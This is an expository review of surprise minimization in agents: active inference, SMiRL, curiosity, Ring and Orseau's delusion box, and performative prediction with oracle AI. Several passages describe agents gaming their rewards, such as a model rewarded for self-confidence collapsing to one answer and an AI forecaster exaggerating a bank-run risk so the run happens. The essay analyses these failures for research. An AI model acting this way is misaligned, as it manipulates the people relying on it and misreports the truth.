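This formula differs from expected free energy only in its first term, which uses what the agent would believe after the new observation instead of what it believes before. Millidge and colleagues argue that theirs is the natural choice, because variational free energy also compares the model with a guess that the agent has already updated.

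Changing this one term reverses the sign of the information gain. Variational free energy increases with complexity, which is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Applying the same formula to observations that haven't happened yet therefore penalizes plans that would teach the agent something. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent that minimized the free energy of the future would pursue reward while exploring as little as possible.

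The strength of the penalty depends on how preferences enter the model. Suppose the agent with the coin has no preferences, and P* is just its ordinary model of what will happen. With exact inference, the free energy of the future is then the entropy of the expected observations, which is 0 for the dark room and 0.69 for both the screen and the cup, so the agent goes to the dark room. If it instead has flat preferences, and they enter the model in the same way as in expected free energy, the penalty cancels against the accuracy term. All three options score 1.61, and the agent is indifferent. It has no reason to lift the cup in either case. So the most direct way of extending free energy into the future can reproduce the original dark room problem.

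Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for information is "present by construction" and doesn't come from variational inference. Variational free energy is useful because it is never smaller than surprisal, and they show that the subtraction removes this guarantee. Expected free energy can be smaller than the surprisal the agent expects under its preferences, and usually is when inference is accurate. Lifting the cup lowers expected free energy from 1.61 to 0.92, but the average surprisal stays at 1.61, so the agent's observations are no closer to what it prefers.

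This is hard to reconcile with *Curious Inferences*, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley wrote with Seth in the same year. There they say that the terms promoting exploration arise naturally from the mathematics and are not "bolted on ad hoc". They cite *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* to show that free energy can be extended into the future in several ways. But in the extension that *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* calls the most natural, the term has the opposite sign from the one their argument needs, so it discourages exploration.

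Millidge and colleagues offer a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between a complete model of what the agent expects to happen under a plan and a complete model of what it would like to happen. This score rewards information without a separate subtraction. It reduces to variational free energy when an observation is available, so an agent could use one quantity for both perception and planning. It also keeps the agent's accurate model separate from its biased one, as Junker and colleagues would recommend given their account of preferences as desires.

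The new score's drawback is that it also rewards unpredictable observations. With exact inference, it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, which leaves only risk. In the coin example, the screen and the cup both get 0.92, and once the agent has seen the coin, it prefers the screen. It then watches noise, like the agent Schwartenbeck and colleagues described. Seth and colleagues say that experiments could distinguish between such scores. In this example, an agent with flat preferences that already knows the coin's position should be indifferent between the dark room and the screen if it minimizes expected free energy, but should choose the screen if it minimizes the new score.

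### Building curiosity into the model

Most later derivations are attempts to recover expected free energy without changing the quantity the agent minimizes. Sajid and colleagues do this by assuming that the agent already believes it will follow informative plans. They show that if the log probability of a plan corresponds to its information gain, expected free energy is an upper bound on a suitably defined surprisal. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) similarly says that planning emerges when one places priors over paths so that they minimize expected free energy.

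Nuijten and colleagues have developed this strategy most fully. They start with variational free energy for a model of the future, then multiply the model by the agent's preferences and by three factors they call epistemic priors. The first gives more weight to plans that leave the future state open, the second to states that produce clear observations, and the third to observations that would teach the agent about the unknown parameters of its model. With these factors, minimizing variational free energy means minimizing the average expected free energy of the plans, plus a complexity term for departing from what the model predicts. An earlier version of their paper, from 2025, called this result the "Expected Free Energy Theorem".

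For a cue that reveals which of two equally likely possibilities is true, the last factor is e raised to the power 0.69, or about 2. This doubles the probability the model assigns to reading the cue, so an agent that acts as its model predicts becomes more likely to read it. The softmax agent favored the cup over the dark room by the same factor.

These priors are unusual because they depend on the agent's current beliefs and have to change whenever it learns something. Using them is mathematically valid, and it lets programmers plan with standard inference software. In the search for the key, this approach also worked in an environment too large for the older methods that Nuijten and colleagues tried. But the derivation shows only that an agent that minimizes variational free energy can be curious if its model includes the right priors, not that every such agent must be. In the T-maze experiment,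 the agents without epistemic priors also minimized variational free energy, or a corrected version of it, and they never visited the cue.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that must also learn how observations arise and what their own actions do. It describes the strategy as "keep the objective and change the model", although the objective also changes slightly. Variational free energy rewards an agent for keeping its choice of action random, and proper planning requires a correction that cancels this reward.

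So Millidge and colleagues seem to be right that information-seeking doesn't follow from minimizing free energy alone. The later work moves the assumption from the score to the priors. The reply from curiosity therefore resembles the reply from prior preferences, since both get the agent out of the dark room with something the theorist put into its model. But a theorist can't use curiosity to explain everything as easily, because a single rule has to cover every case. If an animal with nothing else at stake kept watching a screen it knew to be random, or kept lifting a cup when it already knew what was underneath, the theorist couldn't say it was seeking information.

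## Artificial agents rewarded for predictable observations

Most of the simulated agents described so far had fixed preferences, curiosity or both. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with neither. Their method, "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", rewards an agent only for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited. They wanted to know whether an artificial agent could learn useful skills from a motive to preserve order, which they see in every living organism.

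### A reward for familiar states

A SMiRL agent starts each episode with an empty record. Each time it acts and reaches a new state, it gets a reward equal to the log probability of that state under a model of the states it has visited so far:

reward = ln p(new state | states visited in this episode)

The agent then adds the new state to its record, refits the model to the record, and acts again. The model is a density model, meaning that it estimates how common each state is. The reward is negative surprisal, so maximizing total reward minimizes total surprisal. Between rounds of play, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to favor actions that led to more reward. The agent discards its record at the end of an episode but keeps its policy.

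The policy depends on the density model as well as the current state, so the agent can learn that an action will change which states are familiar to it. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot standing outside in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through many unfamiliar states at first. But the inside of the shelter hardly changes, so the robot's surprisal eventually falls below what it would have been outdoors.

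In their version of the video game Tetris, pieces made of three squares fall onto a board four squares wide and ten high. The density model treats each of the forty squares separately and records how often it has held a block. Suppose every square has been empty 90% of the time. An empty board then earns a reward of 40 × ln 0.9, or −4.2, while a board with blocks in twenty squares earns −48.2. If those twenty squares had been full all along, the half-full board would be the familiar one and would earn more than an empty board. But new pieces keep falling, so a half-full board soon fills up, and the agent can keep seeing familiar boards only by clearing rows.

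### Staying the same in a changing world

After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agents played Tetris without losing, which matched the performance of agents that Berseth and colleagues trained with a penalty for losing. The estimated entropy of the boards the SMiRL agents saw was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for agents that moved at random. Berseth and colleagues also trained curious agents with Random Network Distillation (RND), a 2018 method by Burda and others that rewards an agent for observations it can't yet predict well. The boards these agents saw had an estimated entropy of 18.6. The RND agents kept building new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse during training.

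In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs at the agent. The SMiRL agents learned to dodge them, since an explosion is an unusual sight. Other agents controlled a simulated two-legged robot. In one test the robot started at the edge of a cliff, moving forward at one meter per second, and learned to brace itself against the ground and stop. In another it stood on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it, and it learned to keep its balance. On a platform moving backwards, it learned to jump forward. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tests. Curious agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many different ways to fall.

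An agent that minimizes surprise isn't necessarily passive. If the robot on the pedestal had stopped moving, the next box might have knocked it off, and it would have fallen through positions it had never been in before. The occupant of a dark room can keep surprisal low by doing nothing only because nothing in the room disturbs it.

SMiRL agents can also accept surprise now to avoid it later, but they may need an added incentive to explore before they learn to do so. In a maze that Berseth and colleagues call the Haunted House, enemies chase the agent, and it can escape only by finding doors to a safe room. The doors change places between episodes, so looking for them is surprising. Agents trained with the SMiRL reward alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new locations, the agents learned to search for the doors. Their surprisal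 was higher early in the episode and much lower once they were safe. This supports the argument that curiosity can serve long-run surprise minimization, although here the programmers had to add the curiosity separately.

### What happens when the world is calm

The agents also found easier ways to keep their surprisal low. In Doom, they learned to end the game as soon as possible, because each new game returned them to a similar starting position. In Tetris, they could lose quickly by stacking every piece in the same tower, which produces only a few different boards. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues made the Doom agents invulnerable during training, and in Tetris they emptied the board after a loss but let the episode and the agent's record continue. The agents' skill at both games therefore depends partly on the programmers having removed these two dark rooms. The robot results depend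 on this less, since SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal when every episode had the same length. The robot on the moving platform had more trouble learning with fixed-length episodes.

Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly wherever the world stays calm unless the agent disturbs it. In such a place, they say, an agent may find a low-entropy policy trivially. To measure how calm an environment is, they compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited with the entropy for an agent acting at random:

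| Environment | Change with curiosity (RND) | Change with SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Assault* (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *River Raid* (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum means that an agent can reduce entropy more than it can increase it, which Berseth and colleagues take as a sign of an unstable environment. In *Tetris*, moving at random produces nearly as much variety as curiosity does, while in *Berzerk* most of the variety comes from what the agent does. Because the sum is calculated from the entropy that SMiRL achieved, a negative value partly reflects SMiRL's success and can't independently predict it. In *River Raid*, the SMiRL agent even had more entropy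 than the random one.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) gave the SMiRL reward to an agent in a maze where nothing else moved. The agent learned to stand still and never looked for the exit.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, came even closer to the original thought experiment. They built a grid of four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed color at random. The SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall, partly because they saw only a window of five squares by five and could avoid the lights by looking elsewhere. Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for agents that observe the whole state of their world. An agent that saw all four rooms at once would have had to affect the lights to make its observations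 more predictable.

The two teams got different results on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which the player has to cross a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues report that it was SMiRL's best game, because keeping entropy low meant not getting hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues found that their surprise-minimizing agent scored zero. The teams used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and either result makes sense, since an agent that never leaves the curb won't get hit but won't score either. The results show at least that the goal of minimizing surprise doesn't determine how an agent will play even a simple game.

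### Preferences that come from the agent's own model

Berseth and colleagues also started some episodes with a record that wasn't empty. They filled it with pictures of a Tetris board they wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to look like them. To teach the simulated robot to walk, they put in eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long. The SMiRL reward then sped up learning more than it did with an empty record.

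A record filled in advance works like a prior preference, except that experience gradually dilutes it. The walking recordings contain 2,048 states, so they would still make up 80% of the record after the robot added 500 states of its own. An agent that starts with an empty record can prefer only what has already happened to it in that episode.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty in an agent that does use expected free energy. The agent's memory is a network of points joined by links, which is easier to inspect than a neural network. Each point represents an observation in a particular context, and each link represents a move from one point to another after some action. The agent gets no external reward. It strengthens links that led to correct predictions, and strengthens them more if a longer run of correct predictions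 followed.

Pazem and colleagues wanted the agent to explore before they gave it a goal, but expected free energy requires preferences. They therefore let the agent prefer whatever its own model said would happen next, averaged over the actions it might take. With these preferences, the expected free energy of an action a becomes

G(a) = D[p(next state | a) ‖ p(next state)]

This is the divergence between what would follow the action and what the agent expects without knowing which action it will choose. An agent that minimizes G therefore favors actions whose results are close to what usually happens.

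Suppose two of an agent's three actions keep it in a dark room and the third takes it outside. At first it chooses among them at random, so it expects to stay with probability 2/3 and to leave with probability 1/3. Each action that keeps it there has a score of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and leaving has a score of ln 3, or 1.10. If the agent chooses by a softmax of the negative scores, the probability of leaving falls to 1/5. Leaving is now less expected, so the probability falls to 1/9 and then to 1/17 as the agent recalculates. The agent had no preference for the room at first and acquired one because two of its three actions kept it there.

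Pazem and colleagues recognized this as the dark room problem and solved it by changing the sign of the number that multiplies the scores in the softmax, so that actions with a high expected free energy became more likely. In the example, this raises the probability of leaving to 1/2, and the probability then alternates between 1/3 and 1/2. The change doesn't make the agent favor actions just because their results are random. If the third action led at random to one of eight places outside, its score would still be ln 3, because the score depends on how distinctive the action's results are.

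They call this an easy solution, and it is easy to program. But while the agent explores, it maximizes the quantity that agents normally minimize under active inference. Whether the agents that Millidge and colleagues described would explore or avoid learning also depended on the sign of a term, and the theorist again had to choose the sign that gave the desired behavior.

In the main test, agents explored a grid of nine squares, some of which smelled the same, so they had to remember their route to know where they were. By the end of training, the best exploring agents and the best agents with a goal could both make up to 69 correct predictions in a row on average, compared with 60 for agents that acted at random. The agents with a goal learned faster, reaching 65 correct predictions in a row after 17,500 episodes, while the explorers needed 28,000. But the explorers' models were more reliable.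 When Pazem and colleagues made all the agents act at random, the middle half of the explorers made between 36 and 40 correct predictions in a row, and the middle half of the others made between 25 and 39. None of the exploring agents used the original sign, so the return to the dark room follows from the equations, but Pazem and colleagues did not observe it.

### The noisy screen and agents that switch

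Rewarding an agent for surprise gets it out of the dark room but creates the opposite problem, where the agent can't stop watching something unpredictable, such as static on a television. Schmidhuber described this example in 2010, and researchers now call it the noisy TV problem. If an agent treats every prediction error as a sign of something new, static will always seem new because no agent can learn to predict it.

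Fickinger and colleagues show how strong the attraction can be. If an agent can divide its time freely and maximizes the entropy of its observations, it spends time in each place in proportion to e raised to the power of the entropy of what it sees there. Suppose three rooms are empty and the fourth has ten lights, each red or green at random. The entropy in the fourth room is 10 ln 2, or 6.93, so the agent spends 1,024 times as long there as in each empty room, or 99.7% of its time. In their experiments with four rooms, the flashing lights distracted the agents trained with RND.

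The usual remedy is to reward information gain instead of surprise, as expected free energy does. Fickinger and colleagues object that this requires estimating how much of an agent's uncertainty learning could remove, which is hard with large neural networks. In their method, two policies, Control and Explore, alternate in controlling the same agent. Control gets the SMiRL reward for predictable observations, while Explore is rewarded for leaving the agent somewhere that makes Control's next turn surprising.

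If Control can always get back to a dark room within its turn, Explore gains nothing by leaving the agent in front of flashing lights. It can keep Control surprised only by taking the agent to different parts of the world, so that Control ends up in different dark rooms. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the agent will get close enough to every state to reach it within one turn. In their experiments, the agent visited all four rooms during training. Control first learned to go to a dark room, then Explore learned to go back to the lights, and finally Control learned to lock the door so that Explore couldn't go back. The combined agent also did better than the other methods in three of four Atari games.

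Hugessen and colleagues use a single policy and let it choose at the start of each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. To decide which works better, the agent compares the entropy H of its observations with the entropy of an agent that acts at random:

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

Suppose acting at random gives an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise gives 4 and seeking it gives 11. The feedback is 0.6 for avoiding surprise and 0.1 for seeking it, so the agent will mostly avoid surprise. In a motionless maze, where avoiding surprise barely changes the entropy, the agent will mostly seek it.

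This worked in the simple environments where Hugessen and colleagues tested it. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the exit, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived. They also designed a game in which butterflies fly around at random and disappear when the player catches them. On a large map, the agent learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies, because a map with fewer moving butterflies is more predictable. On a small map, the two strategies had about the same effect on entropy, and the agent learned to seek surprise, which meant avoiding the butterflies.

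The feedback measures how much influence the agent has over entropy, which may be unrelated to what a designer wants. In simplified versions of the Atari games *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, agents trained to score points ended up with about the same entropy as agents that acted at random. Entropy has so little to do with the score in these games that correctly choosing whether to raise or lower it is little help.

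### Agents that can rewrite their inputs

All these agents had to act in their environment to change what they observed. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines an agent that can change its observations directly. The agent does this with a "delusion box", a device between it and the world that runs any program the agent gives it. The program can pass the world's signals on unchanged or replace them with whatever the agent chooses.

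Ring and Orseau considered idealized agents with unlimited computing power. One of them, the prediction-seeking agent, gets one point each time it correctly predicts its next input. They argue that it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence and ignore the world from then on. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the possibilities the agent had considered, weighted by their probability. If it initially gave the box a 1/1,024 chance of existing, about ten mistakes are enough to convince it. It would have to make many more mistakes to learn how the rest of a complicated world works, and it can avoid them by using the box.

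An agent that maximizes a reward signal would also use the box, to set its reward to the maximum, but it can leave its other inputs alone and continue to see the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace all its inputs, which makes it blind. This matters if something in the world can damage it. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma", because the agent needs information to protect itself, but getting information means making prediction errors. The animal in the dark room faces the same dilemma, since it has to put up with surprises to find food.

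Ring and Orseau found only one kind of agent that wouldn't use the box all the time. Orseau had proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Its only goal is to explore its world as fully as possible, which it does by trying to rule out as many theories about the world as it can. The box shows the agent only what the agent has told it to show, which rules out nothing about the world outside, so the agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a full proof, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Avoiding the box is limited support for such a broad conclusion, since an agent that wants only knowledge has no reason to care what its experiments do to anyone else.

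The early version of this agent also had a problem with noise. In a world without randomness, the agent learns something from every observation it didn't predict, so seeking entropy and seeking information are the same. They differ in a random world, as with the screen and the coin under the cup. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) therefore lists entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents as separate kinds. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau et al. define a later version that doesn't count noise as information. They show that it also avoids traps it couldn't escape from and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

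A language model rewarded for confidence in its own answers has something like a delusion box, because it writes the text whose probability determines the reward. Suppose that, for each question, a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The more frequent answer is correct for 70% of the questions and the other is correct for the rest, so the model is right 54% of the time. Its average surprisal at its own answers is 0.67. If training makes it always give the more frequent answer, the surprisal falls to zero and its accuracy rises to 70%, even though the training provides no information about which answers are correct. But the surprisal would also be zero, and the reward just as high, if the model gave the same one-word answer to every question. An improvement early in training is therefore no evidence that more training of the same kind will be safe.

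### People as the source of surprise

The agents in Tetris and Doom reduced the disturbance from falling blocks and fireballs. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied the SMiRL reward to a system whose observations are people's behavior. Its controller sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who then shift their use to cheaper hours. The controller's main reward depends on what the energy costs the building. Arnold and colleagues added a weighted SMiRL reward, calculated from how much electricity the workers used in each hour of the day. They tested the controller on simulated workers to prepare for an experiment in a real building.

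For each hour, the density model keeps the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past use. If the workers use an amount s in that hour, the SMiRL reward is

−ln σ − (s − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose average use in some hour is 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If the workers use exactly 100 units, the reward for that hour is −2.30, and if they use 120, it is −4.30. If the controller gets the workers to vary less, so that the standard deviation falls to 5, the reward for average use rises to −1.61. These rewards would be the same for the same deviations from an average of 200 units. This part of the reward therefore gives the controller a reason to make the workers' days more alike, but no reason to save energy.

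Arnold and colleagues say that minimizing the controller's surprise is equivalent to minimizing how much people's energy use changes from day to day. They think this is also good for the workers, who wouldn't have to cope with an unstable system, and they expected it to help the controller learn. With a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, the controller settled on its final prices after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without it. Both versions eventually reached the same energy reward, but the workers' energy use was more regular with the SMiRL reward. A weight of 0.01 made no noticeable difference. With weights of 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than without the SMiRL reward and never reached the best prices. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much surprise minimization may have kept it from exploring.

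Even at the best weight, the controller got the workers to use large amounts of electricity just before the expensive hours began. The building's costs were low, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them. They attribute the peaks to the simulation, which didn't count the effect on the grid, and say that a different reward could spread demand more evenly. They add that the simulated workers always shifted their use when prices were high, so the controller learned to rely on this to make their behavior consistent. Real office workers may not respond to prices so reliably.

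## Forecasts that change the outcome they are scored on

The electricity controller could set prices, and the Tetris agents could move blocks. Some predictors can only announce a forecast, but they still influence events if people act on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely. They note that forecasts of traffic, crime and stock prices can also be performative.

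Some AI researchers have proposed "oracle AI", which would make forecasts but wouldn't pursue goals. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, accept that such a system could be safer than one that acts. They ask whether the usual ways of scoring forecasts would still reward it for honesty if its forecasts affected the outcomes they predicted.

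### Honesty when the odds can respond

When a forecast can't change the odds of the outcome, a forecaster can get the best expected log score only by forecasting honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast can't affect the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956. If the event's probability instead depends on the forecast q, as some function f(q), the expected loss is

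L(q) = H(f(q)) + D(f(q) ‖ q)

The forecaster can now lower the entropy term too, by choosing a forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

Suppose a website forecasts the probability that a bakery will sell out by noon. If the forecast is below 0.8, nobody changes their plans, and the bakery sells out half the time. If it is 0.8 or more, people hurry to the shop, which then sells out 95% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once people have reacted to it. The expected loss is 0.693 nats for announcing 0.5 and 0.199 for announcing 0.95, so the forecast that causes the rush gets the better expected log score. Even a forecast of 0.8, which is 15 percentage points too low, has a lower expected loss (0.292) than the accurate forecast of 0.5.

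The forecaster who announces 0.95 is telling the truth, because the event has a probability of 0.95 once the forecast is announced. The expected log loss of a self-consistent forecast like this one is the entropy of the outcome, so the log score ranks self-consistent forecasts by how predictable they make the outcome. The ranking would be the same if the event were a bank run or a riot. The forecast of 0.95 is the equivalent of the dark room, except that the forecaster makes the outcome predictable by announcing the forecast.

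In other cases the best-scoring forecast isn't even accurate. Suppose people respond gradually, so that the bakery sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, but a forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating:

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.006 | 0.653 |
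| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.602 | 0.036 | 0.638 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.092 | 0.655 |

The loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.82, although the bakery then sells out only about 71% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the loss because a small error adds very little divergence. Raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the entropy by about 0.002 nats and adds only about 0.00005 nats of divergence, roughly a fortieth as much. As the forecast moves further from the truth, the divergence added by each step grows faster than the drop in entropy, and beyond 0.82 it is larger.

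A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, as when people avoid a shop because they expect it to sell out. If the probability is 0.9 − 0.5q, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.6, but the forecaster now does best by announcing about 0.575, which raises the true probability to about 0.61. This lowers the expected loss by only 0.0025 nats, compared with 0.035 in the previous example, so the benefit of shifting the forecast depends heavily on which way people respond. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely the predictions of a forecaster with great influence over a market are to be self-negating rather than self-fulfilling.

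### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues name the two kinds of forecast that differed in the bakery example. Let L(a, b) be the expected loss from announcing a when the odds are those that result from announcing b. A forecast q is performatively optimal if no forecast x has L(x, x) lower than L(q, q), a comparison that accounts for how people would react to x. It is performatively stable if no x has L(x, q) lower than L(q, q), which keeps people's reaction to q fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. With gradual responses, 0.6 was stable and 0.82 was optimal. With the threshold, 0.5 and 0.95 were both stable, and 0.95 was also optimal.

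"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, scored by squared error. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.25(q − 0.5), where q is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 0.633, which matches the coin's resulting probability of heads. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected squared error, is 0.7, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time.

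An engineer can reach a stable forecast without knowing how people react, by repeatedly refitting the model to the latest data. If the bakery sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5q and the first forecast is 0.3, the next forecasts are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, approaching 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model under three conditions: the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, the slope of the loss function doesn't change too abruptly, and the loss function curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. If any one of them fails, retraining may not settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems.

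Sometimes no forecast is stable. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and each is completely wrong. Medical warnings can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a patient's risk of a heart attack is 40% without a drug and 20% with it, and doctors prescribe the drug if the forecast risk is at least 30%. A forecast of 40% leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the patient untreated, with a risk of 40%. No forecast would be accurate, but a forecast of at least 30% is more useful because it gets the patient treated.

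Researchers disagree about whether to aim for stability or optimality. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie close together when the loss curves strongly enough and the data respond weakly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can still have a much higher loss than an optimal one, and they develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense if the loss measures something the decision maker wants to reduce, such as money lost on bad loans. But someone who asks for the probability of a bank run wants an accurate answer and uses log loss only as a means of getting one. An optimal forecaster may give a less accurate answer if that lowers the loss.

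Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat self-consistent forecasts as the standard of honesty, since people can safely base decisions on them. They add that honesty isn't enough, because some self-consistent forecasts lead to much worse outcomes than others. They say that a very capable oracle ideally wouldn't consider how to influence the world.

### Can a different scoring rule help?

Squared error, the other common scoring rule, rewards exaggeration even more than the log score does at the bakery with gradual responses. Its expected loss falls steadily as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, so the best forecast is that the bakery is certain to sell out, even though it sells out only 80% of the time. The log score at least prevents this, because its penalty for a false certainty is infinite.

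*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome of a yes-or-no question. Oesterheld and colleagues study questions with any finite number of answers. They assume that the expert knows how each forecast would change the odds and that the person asking doesn't.

They first prove that no strictly proper rule is always safe. For any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some probability, there is a world where that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet another forecast scores higher. The proof starts from a world that makes every forecast come true. Every forecast is then accurate, but under any strictly proper rule some still score higher than others. Next, they change the world so that the actual odds always end up a little closer to the chosen forecast than the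 announced odds were. This makes the chosen forecast the only accurate one, but the change can be small enough that a forecast that scored higher before still does.

Such a world might seem contrived, so they also ask how often the problem arises. Suppose nature draws the function f at random from a smooth family of functions, without favoring any exact value or slope, and the scoring rule is smooth too. Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between certainty and impossibility is both accurate and optimal. For a yes-or-no question under the log score, an optimal forecast of this kind must satisfy

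(q − f(q)) / [q(1 − q)] = f′(q) ln[q / (1 − q)]

The left side is zero if the forecast is accurate. The right side is then zero only if the forecast is exactly 0.5 or if a small change in the forecast wouldn't change the odds. The theorem doesn't apply to the bakery with a threshold because the response to the forecast isn't smooth. Once the forecast is above 0.8, changing it slightly doesn't affect customers, so the forecaster has no reason to announce anything except the true figure of 0.95. The forecaster still has a reason to cause the rush, so accuracy alone isn't evidence that the score is harmless.

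The error has a limit, which depends on how much influence the forecaster has. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the resulting probability by at most half of f's steepest slope. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points moves the probability by at most one point, the error can't exceed five points. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that errors can reach this limit for slopes up to 0.5, under both squared error and the log score.

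If the person asking knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the error on a yes-or-no question as small as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must make the stakes vary enormously with the probability, and that this variation grows exponentially as the person asking demands more accuracy. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. For questions with three or more answers, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the best possible bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

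To see what errors are typical, researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, where the odds depended linearly on the forecast. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to overestimating one outcome by seven percentage points and underestimating another by seven. The error depended more on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how strongly the world responded to the forecast. Nobody has shown that real audiences react as these toy worlds do, but the results suggest that the problem doesn't require an unusual audience.

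Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the log score, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.325 nats, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. If the AI may also exaggerate, its best forecast is one that makes a run likely. Their formula for the readers' response implies that the best low forecast is about 0.055, with a loss of 0.301. The best forecast overall is about 0.97, with a loss of 0.252, and it leads to a run 94% of the time. Exaggerating the danger reduces the loss more than exaggerating the safety because readers in this example respond more strongly to a change in the forecast near 0.9 than near 0.1.

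A forecaster's influence also grows with its audience. If a single household reads a forecast of a bank run, the bank's prospects hardly change. But a prediction service that almost everyone consulted about politics, markets and science would have some influence over most of what people ask about, even if it could only answer questions. The possible reduction in loss also grows with the number of answers. An honest forecast of a yes-or-no event has an expected loss of at most 0.69 nats. For a question with a thousand equally likely answers, the expected loss is 6.91 nats, and a forecast that led everyone to one of those answers could remove nearly all of it.

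*Predicting perverse donors* argues that a predictor whose only power is to make predictions could lead people to do things they would never have thought of. According to the paper, this would depend on how self-confirming these unusual outcomes are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the predictor can search well enough to find them. Both conditions are hard to meet, and even if a score rewards such a forecast, training may not produce a predictor that looks for one.

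### Prognoses that doctors act on

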